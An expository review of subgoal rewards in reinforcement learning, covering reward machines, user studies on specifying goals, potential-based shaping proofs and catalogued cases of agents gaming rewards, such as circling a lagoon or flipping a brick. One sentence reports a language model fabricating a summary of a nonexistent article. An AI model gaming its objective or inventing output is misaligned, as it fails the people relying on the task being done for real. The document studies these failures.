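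Varricchione and colleagues instead compute every plan that reaches the goal, leave steps unordered wherever the order doesn't matter, and build a single machine that accepts all the plans. They prove that the best policy under this machine gets at least as much reward as the best policy under a machine built from any one plan. Their agents also got more reward in three crafting tasks. However, the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Someone also still has to describe the actions, and the proof that the best policy under the machine is also best for the real task holds only if that description captures everything relevant. The method therefore still depends on foresight, as Vicente complained that lists of steps do, but the foresight is needed to describe the domain rather than to write the plan.

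Qian and colleagues split the reward into one part for choosing a subtask and another for carrying it out. The choosing reward, H(o⁻, s, o), depends on the subtask just finished (o⁻), the current state (s) and the subtask the agent picks next (o). The executing reward, L(s, o, a), depends on the state, the current subtask and the action (a). A designer could use H to reward a nursing robot for reading the chart before it fetches a drug, and L to reward it for moving slowly while it carries a needle.

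The reward for choosing subtasks accounts for only the previous subtask, so anything earlier has to be visible in the state. One previous subtask would not be enough for the identity checks, because whether a third comparison completes the chain depends on both earlier ones.

| Form of reward | What it records about the past | What it keeps of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus per subgoal | Nothing | The list of subgoals |
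| Reward machine | One of a finite number of machine states | Order, conditions, loops and stopping rules, but not unlimited counts |
| Separate rewards for choosing and executing | The previous subtask | Which subtask should follow which, and how to carry out each |

### Preferences about subtasks

The strongest claim for putting subtasks into the reward comes from Qian and colleagues, who prove that a reward on state and action alone, which they call flat, cannot express some orderings. Suppose a rescue robot is standing empty-handed at a depot, having just delivered either food or medical supplies, and the designer wants it to fetch more of whatever it delivered last. If the robot's description of the world is the same in both cases, they are a single state, s*. A flat reward assigns only one number to walking towards the food in s*, but the designer needs a high number if the robot last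 delivered food and a low number if it last delivered medical supplies. The choosing reward can assign both because it also depends on the previous subtask, o⁻, which differs between the two cases.

The proof depends on the state not recording the last delivery. If it did, the two cases would be different states, and a flat reward could treat them differently. A reward machine solves the problem in the same way, by adding its own state to that of the environment. Subtasks are one convenient way to supply the memory that a flat reward lacks.

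Qian and colleagues then tested the idea in three simulated domains. In Rescue World, a robot delivers food and medical supplies. It should finish delivering one type before switching to the other, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying anything. In iTHOR, a household simulator, a robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. It should alternate between apples and eggs, and keep away from a stool when dealing with an egg. In Kitchen, an agent makes a salad and should chop the vegetables in a particular order.

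GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the rewards from descriptions of these preferences. It produced 24 candidate rewards per method in each domain. The researchers discarded code that did not run and policies that did not complete the task, then scored the remaining policies against rewards they had written by hand. They counted a policy as expert-level if it achieved the highest possible score on the preferences.

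| Domain | No reward for the preferences | Flat reward | Choosing and executing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These percentages come from a small number of policies. The Rescue World figures are consistent with 9 out of 13 policies for the split reward and 1 out of 8 for the flat one. Qian and colleagues attribute the flat reward's successes at ordering deliveries to coincidence. With no reward for the preferences, 20% of policies still got that ordering right.

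The researchers also recruited people online to watch videos of the agents and rate from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the written preferences. Thirty people gave usable answers, 15 for each of two domains. In Rescue World, the average rating for finishing one type of supply first was 4.76 with the split reward and 2.42 with the flat one. The overall ratings were closer, at 4.64 and 3.46, because both methods did about equally well at avoiding hazards. In Kitchen, the average rating for chopping order was 4.47 with the split reward and 1.70 with the flat one.

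Kitchen is the most informative of the three domains because its state shows which vegetables the agent has already chopped. A flat reward can therefore express the preference, and when the researchers wrote one by hand, every policy reached expert level. GPT-4o succeeded only once. Its flat reward had to use coordinates to detect that the agent was chopping an onion, whereas the split reward could refer to the subtask "chop onion". Subtasks therefore seem to supply missing memory and also to make a reward easier to write correctly, even when memory isn't a problem.

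The flat rewards failed when the memory was missing. Some of GPT-4o's code used the robot's position to guess which item it had last delivered. In iTHOR, the code penalised the robot for being close to the stool only when it picked up or put down an egg, so the robot did not avoid the stool on the way. GPT-4o wrote these poor proxies because the form of the reward gave it nothing better to refer to.

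This does not establish that subgoal rewards express intent better in general. Every preference in the experiment concerned the order or execution of subtasks, which is what the split reward can describe. The split and flat rewards might have expressed a preference about the result, such as undamaged supplies, equally well. The flat baseline had no record of the previous subtask, and the researchers tested neither a flat reward with that record nor a reward machine. They note that nobody has studied how easily people can specify reward machines.

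The experiment also did not compare subgoals with outcomes, because every agent, including those not rewarded for following the preferences, received both the ordinary task reward and a reward for completing each subtask. The researchers measured whether agents followed the stated preferences, not whether they resisted gaming. A policy could follow those preferences perfectly while exploiting something nobody had written down.

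### What people list as a goal

GPT-4o worked from preferences that the researchers had already put into words. People with no training in AI may find it harder to specify what they want, and *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) studied what goes wrong. Participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to pick up a passenger and charge its battery. They then specified the behaviour both as a goal, by listing the facts that the robot should make true, and as a reward, by filling in a grid of scores for taking each action while each fact was true.

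Rani and colleagues expected people to do better with goals than with rewards, but in the main study, where 15 people each specified all three tasks, 82% of the goals were wrong, compared with 53% of the rewards. The most common mistake was to include an intermediate fact. Someone who had watched the robot carry the suitcase and put it down might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" along with where the suitcase ended up. Everything on such a list must be true at once, at the end. The robot can't still be holding a suitcase it has put down, so the goal is unachievable.

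These participants had understood the task, but they described it as a procedure, and the form had no place for one. An analyst using hierarchical task analysis would have put "hold the suitcase" under a plan specifying when to stop. A reward machine can also represent that stopping condition, as an event that moves the machine to its next state. Rani and colleagues suggest reward machines as one way to make rewards easier for users to work with.

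Two follow-up studies weakened the apparent advantage of rewards. In the first, animations added to the videos showed when a fact stopped being true. The error rate fell to 27% for goals and 33% for rewards, but only five people took part, and the difference between the two rates is one specification out of 15. In the second, 15 people specified only the suitcase task and gave scores to facts without mentioning actions. One-third of the goals and one-third of the rewards were wrong.

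Rani and colleagues conclude from the second follow-up that mentioning actions had helped people write rewards. But the error rate for rewards was lower in that follow-up than in the main study, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. The error rate for goals also fell sharply, even though the change concerned only the scores, so the choice of task may explain much of the result. The evidence better supports the finding that a small change in how people see the task can remove most of the errors in their goals.

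People also tended to specify too much rather than too little, the opposite of what Rani and colleagues had predicted. They point out that too much detail can rule out creative solutions, while too little can lead to specification gaming. This finding seems to favor subgoals, but the agents in these tasks could not get stuck in loops, so the study could not show whether a score for holding a suitcase would lead a robot to pick it up again and again.

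Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, collected subgoals from people and used them to train agents. Ten people each chose two subgoals in a four-room maze and two in a pinball game. Another five described in their own words, as if teaching their child, how a robot arm should pick up an object and move it. All five gave the same two subgoals: reach a position from which the arm can grasp the object, then grasp it. In the maze, half the participants chose a hallway. People therefore seem to agree fairly well on the subgoals of simple physical tasks.

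How the researchers converted subgoals into a reward mattered more than where the subgoals came from. In the naive version, each subgoal state had a score and the agent received the change in score at every move, so it gained a bonus on reaching a subgoal and lost it on leaving. In Okudo and Yamada's version, the score rose with each subgoal reached and stayed up afterwards. Both are forms of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

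In the maze, agents with the naive version took an average of 376 episodes to learn to finish within 50 steps. Agents without subgoals took 54, and those with the cumulative version, which used the same subgoals as the naive one but kept a record of them, took 36. The difference between 54 and 36 was not statistically significant, but both groups learned significantly faster than the naive one. The naive version was also the slowest with the robot arm, though not in pinball.

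Random subgoals were nearly as good as human ones in the maze and in pinball. Okudo and Yamada attribute this to the chance that a random state lies on a good route, which they put at about 65% in the maze and 20% in pinball. With the robot arm, where no random state lay on a good route, agents took 175 rounds of training to reach a 60% success rate with random subgoals and 75 with human ones. Human knowledge therefore mattered most in the task where a useful subgoal was hardest to find by chance. The study measured only how fast agents learned, so it provides no evidence about gaming. The same is true of *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025), which generates subgoals from an expert's simplified map of the task.

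### Scoring each state on its own

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts to write rewards for a task called Hungry Thirsty. Most were PhD students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, so drinking is a subgoal.

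The experts had an hour to train the best agent they could. They chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All the available algorithms could learn from a simple reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the experts added other rewards or penalties.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the real aim. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward that failed to express the task in at least some layouts, even though the task had one subgoal and the reward had four numbers.

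The main cause was how the experts chose the numbers. Most (83%) ranked the states by how good each one seemed. One expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and the other two states were in between. The expert assigned 1 to neither, 0.3 to hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to both. The ranking is sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever.

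Adding up the rewards shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller grid the researchers used. On a lucky trip, the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way. It then eats for about ten steps, earning roughly 10, until it gets thirsty again. On the walk back, it loses 9 × 1 = 9. The trip takes 28 steps and earns about 3.7, while staying at the water for 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

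Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this did not always help. One expert warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state a reward of 0.5 in the final version. When food and water were far apart, the agent stayed at the water.

An earlier study found a reward that encourages drinking without this flaw in a version of this task. The agent receives −0.05 at each step when it is hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it is hungry but not thirsty. Drinking reduces the penalty, but the agent still receives a small one at every step it stands at the water, so it has a reason to move on.

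Booth and colleagues studied one artificial task, and the experts could not write a reward machine or limit a bonus to once per visit. Still, anyone who converts a task analysis into points could naturally make the same mistake. A nurse asked to rate the value of each step in the table of bedside steps would produce a ranking like the experts'. The nurse would be judging each step as part of a normal round, but a system trained on the points could repeat the steps that earn them.

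### Asking why each objective matters

Knox, who worked on the Hungry Thirsty study, and Shi later proposed a way to keep intermediate steps out of the reward as far as possible. They start with whatever objectives people list and keep asking why each one matters until they reach objectives that matter for their own sake, which they call fundamental. The idea comes from Ralph Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, in which he advises people to decide what they value before looking at the available options.

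Shi and Knox use the example of a car journey. A designer might begin with the aims of avoiding traffic, construction and tolls, taking fuel-efficient routes, and driving safely and smoothly. Avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time, avoiding tolls and saving fuel because they reduce cost, and driving safely and smoothly because it prevents collisions and discomfort. Shi and Knox then look for measurable outcomes that reflect these reasons: trip duration in seconds, trip cost in dollars, peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and a passenger satisfaction score.

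Rewarding a short trip instead of traffic avoidance can change the car's route. Suppose the motorway takes 25 minutes in heavy traffic, a quiet country road takes 40, and both cost the same. A bonus for avoiding traffic could send the car along the country road. A reward based on trip duration would favour the motorway, which is what a person who dislikes traffic for the usual reason, that it makes trips longer, would want.

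The outcomes still need weights. Shi and Knox set them by asking someone to compare imaginary trips. If a passenger would rather pay $4 than lose ten minutes, the weight per minute (w₁) and the weight per dollar (w₂) must satisfy 10w₁ > 4w₂. Each answer rules out some of the remaining combinations of weights, and the method chooses questions that rule out as many as possible. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of outcomes. Because people judge whole trips, they can't make the Hungry Thirsty experts' mistake of scoring each moment by itself.

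The approach still relies on proxies. Peak acceleration is a doubtful proxy for collisions, since an emergency stop that avoids hitting a cyclist also produces a high peak. Shi and Knox present no experiment with users or trained agents, so their claim that the method reduces gaming rests on argument.

They suggest breaking an objective with no measurable proxy into more concrete parts, which reintroduces some decomposition. A designer who can't measure a passenger's discomfort could split it into jerk, noise and cabin temperature. But a smooth, quiet car at a pleasant temperature may still make a passenger sick, and the method doesn't guarantee that the parts cover the whole objective.

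Another of their remedies comes much closer to a subgoal reward. If designers can't observe an outcome during training, Shi and Knox advise them to substitute variables that cause it. A set of causes can stand in for an effect if it accounts for every path to that effect in a causal diagram. The diagram has to remain accurate once a system starts optimising those causes. A parcel carried through the gate normally arrives undamaged, but not if the robot learns to throw it from there.

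On a hospital ward, asking why the subgoal "confirm who the patient is" matters would lead to the outcome "no patient receives someone else's drug". The outcome states the intent better and would also allow any of the 16 acceptable sets of checks, but it would be a very weak training signal. If a system misidentified one patient in 1,000, a reward for the outcome would register an error about once in 1,000 patients, and perhaps only after the harm had become visible. A reward for the check would give feedback on every patient, which is the practical reason to keep the subgoal even when everyone agrees on the outcome.

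In other cases, asking why someone wants a subgoal shows that it is only a means. The customer who wants the delivery robot to use the gate is worried about the flowerbeds, so a penalty for damaged flowers would express the wish better than a bonus for using the gate. But some requirements about order can't be restated as requirements about the result. A nurse should ask for a patient's consent before giving an injection. If the nurse asks afterwards and the patient says yes, the patient has still received the drug and given consent, so a reward that depends only on the final state can't distinguish this from asking first. The designer needs a reward that also depends on a record of which came first.

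## How have agents gamed rewards for subgoals?

Researchers have described agents gaming subgoal rewards since at least 1998. In the best-known cases, the agents all collect reward while neglecting the task, but they exploit different flaws. Some agents undid their own progress to earn the reward for it again, and one found subgoals that reset themselves. Others met the wording of a subgoal but not its purpose, or stopped at a subgoal because going further looked worse. Fixing one of these flaws often doesn't fix another.

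### Undoing progress to earn it again

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward as it moved closer to the goal and losing none as it moved away.

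Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same title, reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step loses the agent 1 point, except the step into the goal, which earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each earlier step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so an agent that goes forward and back gains 1 every two steps. Going straight to the goal earns 106 in total, but an agent that keeps going back and forth has more than that after 214 steps and can continue forever. If the designer also deducts 3 for each step back, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping, going forward and back loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

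*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several well-known "bugs" to bonuses that are not potential-based. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells one of its examples, in which a soccer robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this kind of behaviour as switching back and forth between touching and not touching. Losing contact carried no penalty and allowed the robot to touch the ball again.

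Like the delivery robot's pick-up bonus, the reward for touching the ball came without a plan for when to move on.

### Subgoals that reset themselves

The agent steering the boat in the video game CoastRunners could game its reward without undoing anything. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, most people think the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other players. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and progress around the course earns nothing directly. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

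The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

A penalty for riding away from the goal stops the bicycle agent from gaming its reward, but the same penalty might not have stopped the boat agent, because the targets in its loop reappeared on every lap. Rewarding each target only once would have ended the loop.

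Krakovna and colleagues call the targets a shaping reward, but OpenAI says the score did not directly reward the race itself. The case is therefore better evidence against replacing a reward for the outcome with rewards for subgoals than against adding subgoal rewards to it. Adding a reward for finishing would have helped only if it exceeded what the agent could collect in the lagoon.

The score was a reasonable proxy in ordinary play, since a boat that follows the course passes more targets the further it gets. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) uses the boat to introduce its definition of reward hacking. A proxy tracks the true objective over some range of familiar behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when an agent pursues the proxy outside that range and does worse at the true objective. The paper proposes letting the agent pursue the proxy while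 staying close to a reference behaviour. That would rule out circling in the lagoon, though it could presumably also discourage a legitimate new route.

### Meeting the letter of a subgoal

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each run lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. In one version of the reward, the agent received 0.125 per step when its fingertips were close to the first brick, 0.25 when it was holding the brick, and 1 once the bricks were stacked. The program counted the brick as held if it was at least 3 cm above the table, which the paper describes as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

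While researchers were designing the reward, an agent earned the reward for grasping a brick by flipping the brick over. The program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. According to Krakovna and colleagues, this point was the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

The grasping reward was a fixed amount that the agent received once that face was above the threshold. Their article describes it as a reward for the height of the face, which wrongly suggests that a higher brick would have earned more. Placing the brick upside down on top of the other one would have been harder and earned the same grasping reward, so the agent had no reason to try it.

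In Annett's terms, the subgoal was sound, but the feedback was wrong. A person who picks up a brick feels it between their fingers. The program used the height of a measured point as evidence of a grip, which worked only for the ways of raising that point that the designers had considered.

In a second failure, unrelated to measurement, the rewards for reaching and grasping sometimes led the agent to a real grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. Popov and colleagues point out that success late in the task depends on having picked up the brick sensibly. Someone used to stacking bricks would pick one up with the next step in mind, but a separate score for "grasp the brick" does not reflect whether the grasp suits that step.

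### Stopping short of the end

In a third failure, the agent grasped the brick but never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The published values suggest that stacking would still have earned more overall. Holding the brick for all 150 steps earns 150 × 0.25 = 37.5, whereas policies that reliably stack the bricks earn more than 100.

The agent was probably stuck at a local optimum, a behaviour that scores better than any small variation on it. Suppose 50 steps remain, lowering and releasing the brick takes 5 steps without reward, and the agent earns nothing after a failed attempt. Holding on earns 12.5 and a successful attempt earns 45, so trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. An agent that has just learned to grasp is unlikely to stack that reliably.

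*Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) reports something similar in simulated soccer. A striker received small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from far out. It ended up standing on the ball and scored 1.7 goals on average. Another striker had to keep its average reward above a set threshold. The small rewards were not enough for that, so it kept searching and averaged 74 goals. It also earned more reward than the first striker, so here too the better behaviour was available under the same reward.

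*Trajectory First* (2025) produced this kind of failure on purpose, using a penalty instead of a subgoal reward. The paper greatly increased the collision penalty in a task where a simulated robot has to press a button. With an existing training method, the robot learned to avoid the button entirely and its return was close to zero. A second method first guided the robot into a region of high reward and then continued training under the same penalty. All of the resulting policies pressed the button.

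Popov and colleagues had already tried a related remedy that used knowledge of the subgoals without rewarding them. They started training runs at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the agent sometimes began with the brick in its hand. Rewarded only for stacking, the agent learned the whole task within a million steps, but it learned nothing from the same reward when it started from the ordinary position. The method gives the agent no subgoal bonuses to exploit, but it needs a working controller or a human demonstrator to supply the starting points.

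### Keeping subgoals smaller than the goal

In their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces. According to a reader's notes on the passage, *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, the program "may try to achieve its sub-goal at the cost of its ultimate goal". The notes recommend rewarding only the result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

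The chess case shows why limiting repetition may not be enough. A program can capture at most 15 pieces in a game, since nobody captures the king. Suppose a win earns 1, a draw earns 0, and each capture earns 0.1. A checkmate after three captures earns 1.3, while a draw after all 15 earns 1.5. If each capture earned 0.06 instead, all 15 would earn only 0.9, so a draw could never score higher than a win.

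*Evolving Team Darwin United* describes a scoring system that rewarded subgoals, which Andre and Teller used to develop a team for the RoboCup-98 simulated soccer competition. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they generated programs for whole teams, scored them in matches, and altered and recombined them, giving higher-scoring teams more influence on later programs. Rewarding only goals would have made good teams very hard to find, so they also rewarded players for getting near the ball, kicking it, and keeping it in the opponents' half. Each achievement counted for more than all the lesser ones combined, and winning counted most.

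A robot that vibrated beside the ball would have gained very little under Andre and Teller's scoring system. A kick improved the score only if the player saw the ball roll some minimum distance, and kicking could add at most a hundredth of a point in total. Goals could add no more than 10 points, and a draw scored 20 points less than a win, so a 1–0 win beat a 10–10 draw. Andre and Teller explain that once a team had learned to score goals, the smaller rewards had no appreciable effect. They do not report whether any team found another loophole.

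Such a ranking is easier to apply to a finished match than to a robot that needs guidance at every step, and robot designers still combine many weighted reward terms. The robot in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives separate rewards for, among other things, keeping its wheels on the ground, keeping its head from touching the ground, holding the bicycle upright, and matching a set speed and rate of turn. The speed and turning rewards are meant to be highest when the robot matches the set values, so circling like the 1998 bicycle would lose reward unless the robot was supposed to turn.

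### What an outcome reward would have changed

A single reward for the real result would have removed the incentive in all of these cases. Circling on the bicycle, vibrating beside the ball, looping in the lagoon and holding the brick would have earned nothing. Flipping the brick would also have earned nothing if the program could recognise a proper stack.

That protection can make a task harder to learn. When Popov and colleagues used only the stacking reward from the ordinary starting position, the arm neither gamed the task nor learned it. When they added the reward for grasping, the arm slowly learned to grasp. It learned the full task from that position only when they also rewarded it for bringing its fingers closer to the first brick and then for bringing that brick closer to the second.

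Even when the reward is for the outcome, an agent can satisfy its literal description without doing what the designer intended, as easily as it can with a subgoal. Krakovna and colleagues note that even describing the finished stack takes several conditions: the red brick's bottom face must be off the floor, its top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. A designer who forgets the second and third conditions has again rewarded flipping the brick, this time as an outcome.

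Two of their other examples show how a check on an intermediate step could have helped. In one, a simulated hand had to grasp an object, and a person judged its success from a camera image. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to grasp it. A check for contact between the fingers and the object would have exposed this. In the other, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Sliding can earn a reward for distance covered, but a requirement that the feet leave the ground in turn would rule it out.

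In a more recent example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised a nonexistent article during a data-entry job. Checking whether the source file contained any text would have caught the fabrication before anyone looked at the answer.

In each of these three cases, the check works best as a condition on the final reward. The walking robot could march on the spot and collect bonuses indefinitely if it earned one for every lifted foot. If it instead earned its reward for distance only while its feet were leaving the ground in turn, it would earn nothing by marching on the spot or sliding.

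Subgoal rewards can also correct behaviour that has already gone wrong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a game in which the player climbs a series of platforms to reach a joey. To correct an agent that was not doing what they intended, the researchers rewarded it for moving along the route, left on some platforms and right on others, with a smaller reward for moving up. The reward depends on the signed change in position, so a step the wrong way subtracts as much as a step the right way adds. Unlike the 1998 bicycle agent, an agent that paced back and forth on a platform would gain no net reward.

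## When do subgoal rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

An agent that takes a step forward and then a step back has made no progress, so a subgoal reward should leave it no better off. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999. The designer gives every state s a score, Φ(s), known as its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus an extra reward for the change in potential:

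F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. According to the theorem, adding this reward does not change which policies are best, whatever scores the designer chooses.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the result by adding up the extra rewards along a run. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted total is:

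(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁))

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every state in the middle of the run, which leaves only the two ends:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. The other term disappears if the final state has a potential of zero. It also disappears if the run never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. Every run from the same starting state then gains or loses the same amount. As Klassen points out, this holds for all policies, not only the best ones, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

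Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a track has a checkpoint with the finish line one step beyond it. Finishing pays 3 and ends the run. An agent can also leave the checkpoint and return to it every second step. Counting from the agent's first arrival at the checkpoint, the returns are:

| Reward | Circle for ever | Go on to the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Finish only | 0 | 2.70 |
| Finish, plus 1 for each visit to the checkpoint | 5.26 | 3.70 |
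| Finish, plus potential-based reward | 0 | 2.70 |

With a plain bonus, circling earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Finishing earns 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so circling earns more. In the last row, the checkpoint has a potential of 1 and every other state has 0. Arriving at the checkpoint then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Leaving earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.9 because it comes a step later. These cancel, so circling earns nothing, and finishing earns 2.7, the same as without the extra reward.

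Waiting at the checkpoint doesn't increase the agent's total reward either. Each step there earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and an endless wait cancels exactly the 0.9 that the agent gained by arriving. The robot arm that held a brick and never stacked it could not have gained from a reward of this kind.

Leaving γ out of the formula can make circling the best behaviour again. If the designer added 1 on arrival and subtracted 1 on departure, each lap would yield a net discounted reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, or 0.53 over endless laps. Finishing would still yield more in this example, at 2.8. But if the reward for finishing were 0.4 instead of 3, finishing would yield only 0.46, less than circling.

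### The conditions

The potential of the final state matters most when a run can end in more than one place. Grześ gives the example of an agent that can end its run at a goal with no reward or at one with a reward of 100. If the designer gives the first goal a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the first is worth 1,000γ to the agent and the second 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

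Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the last step, but that isn't enough, because the designer could have put the same lopsided scores on the states just before the goals. Setting the potential to zero wherever the run stops solves this, because the last step then subtracts the extra reward the agent has accumulated.

This applies to time limits too. Suppose the delivery robot has a potential of 0.1 while it holds the parcel, and training cuts off every run after 50 steps. A robot still holding the parcel at step 50 would keep about 0.06 in reward for a delivery it never made, unless the designer treated the potential as zero at the cut-off. The same state can keep its potential of 0.1 in runs that continue past it.

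Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the formula is necessary, in the sense that any extra reward of another form changes the best policy in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in the designer's own environment. In the checkpoint example, a plain bonus of 0.5 per visit is harmless because circling earns 2.63 and finishing earns 3.2. If the reward at the finish were 1 instead of 3, the same bonus would make circling best.

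Knowing part of the environment may not give the designer a wider choice of safe rewards. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) consider a designer who knows only that certain moves are impossible, such as passing through a wall. They prove that potential-based shaping is still the only form guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged, provided that whenever two states can follow the same state, the agent might be able to choose between them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises every change to the reward that preserves the best policies when the designer knows the task fully.

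Keeping bonuses small is not a general substitute for the formula. Giving the chess program 0.06 per capture and 1 for a win kept the score for any draw below the score for a win. But results are uncertain, and training raises the average score. A style that took all 15 pieces, won 60% of its games and drew the rest would average 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. A style that took three pieces and won 90% would average 1.08. With a potential of 0.06 per capture, reset to zero at the end of the game, the style that won more often would have the higher average.

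### What the potential is for

A potential can't affect which policy is best, but it can make that policy easier or harder to find. The ideal potential for a state is its optimal value, the best return still available from there. Klassen notes that this choice makes the best shaped return zero from every state, which would make learning easy. The learner would then only have to look one step ahead to choose well. Nobody has the optimal values before the task is solved, so designers approximate them.

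Subgoals are one source of approximations. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Each flag therefore raised the potential by t/5. The state had to record which flags the agent had picked up, as a reward machine would. An analyst could turn an ordered list of subgoals into a potential in the same way.

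Several reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how good each action is in each state and correct those estimates with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner whose initial estimates come from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the extra rewards. The potential is therefore a first guess about progress that experience can correct.

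According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can still waste exploration and slow learning, although the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. In Okudo and Yamada's maze, agents learned more slowly with the naive potential than with no subgoals.

Some recent work builds on the guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) extends it to exploration bonuses whose effect on the return depends on the agent's actions. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) generates a potential automatically from a ranked list of requirements. In one example, a car on a walled track must never hit the walls (safety) and must complete a lap in bounded time (the target). Five further requirements, such as smooth steering, concern comfort. The credit for progress depends on safety, and the credit for comfort depends on both,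 so the designer does not have to tune weights.

Berducci and colleagues prove that their shaping preserves the best policies, and they report more comfortable driving. If comfort appears only in the potential, however, the proof implies that a jerky lap and a smooth one are equally good in terms of the final return. The smoother driving would then have to come from how learning happened to proceed, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

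### Preserving a flaw or correcting it

The same limitation applies to specification gaming. Under the delivery robot's outcome reward, throwing the parcel had a return of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for carrying it. If the designer gives one potential to holding the parcel and another to passing the gate, with zero potential at the start and the end, neither return changes. No potential can close the gap, because the theorem holds for any behaviour that scores well, including unwanted behaviour that exploits flaws in the outcome reward.

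Subgoals meant to correct the outcome reward must therefore change which policy is best, so the guarantee no longer holds. The gate bonus of 0.1, given once, adds 0.078 to the return of a proper delivery, slightly more than the throw's lead of 0.071. A bonus of 0.09 would have been slightly too small. Even 0.1 would be too small if the robot learned to get the parcel over the fence by step 26 instead of step 30. The designer has to know how much each shortcut gains, including any that no robot has found yet.

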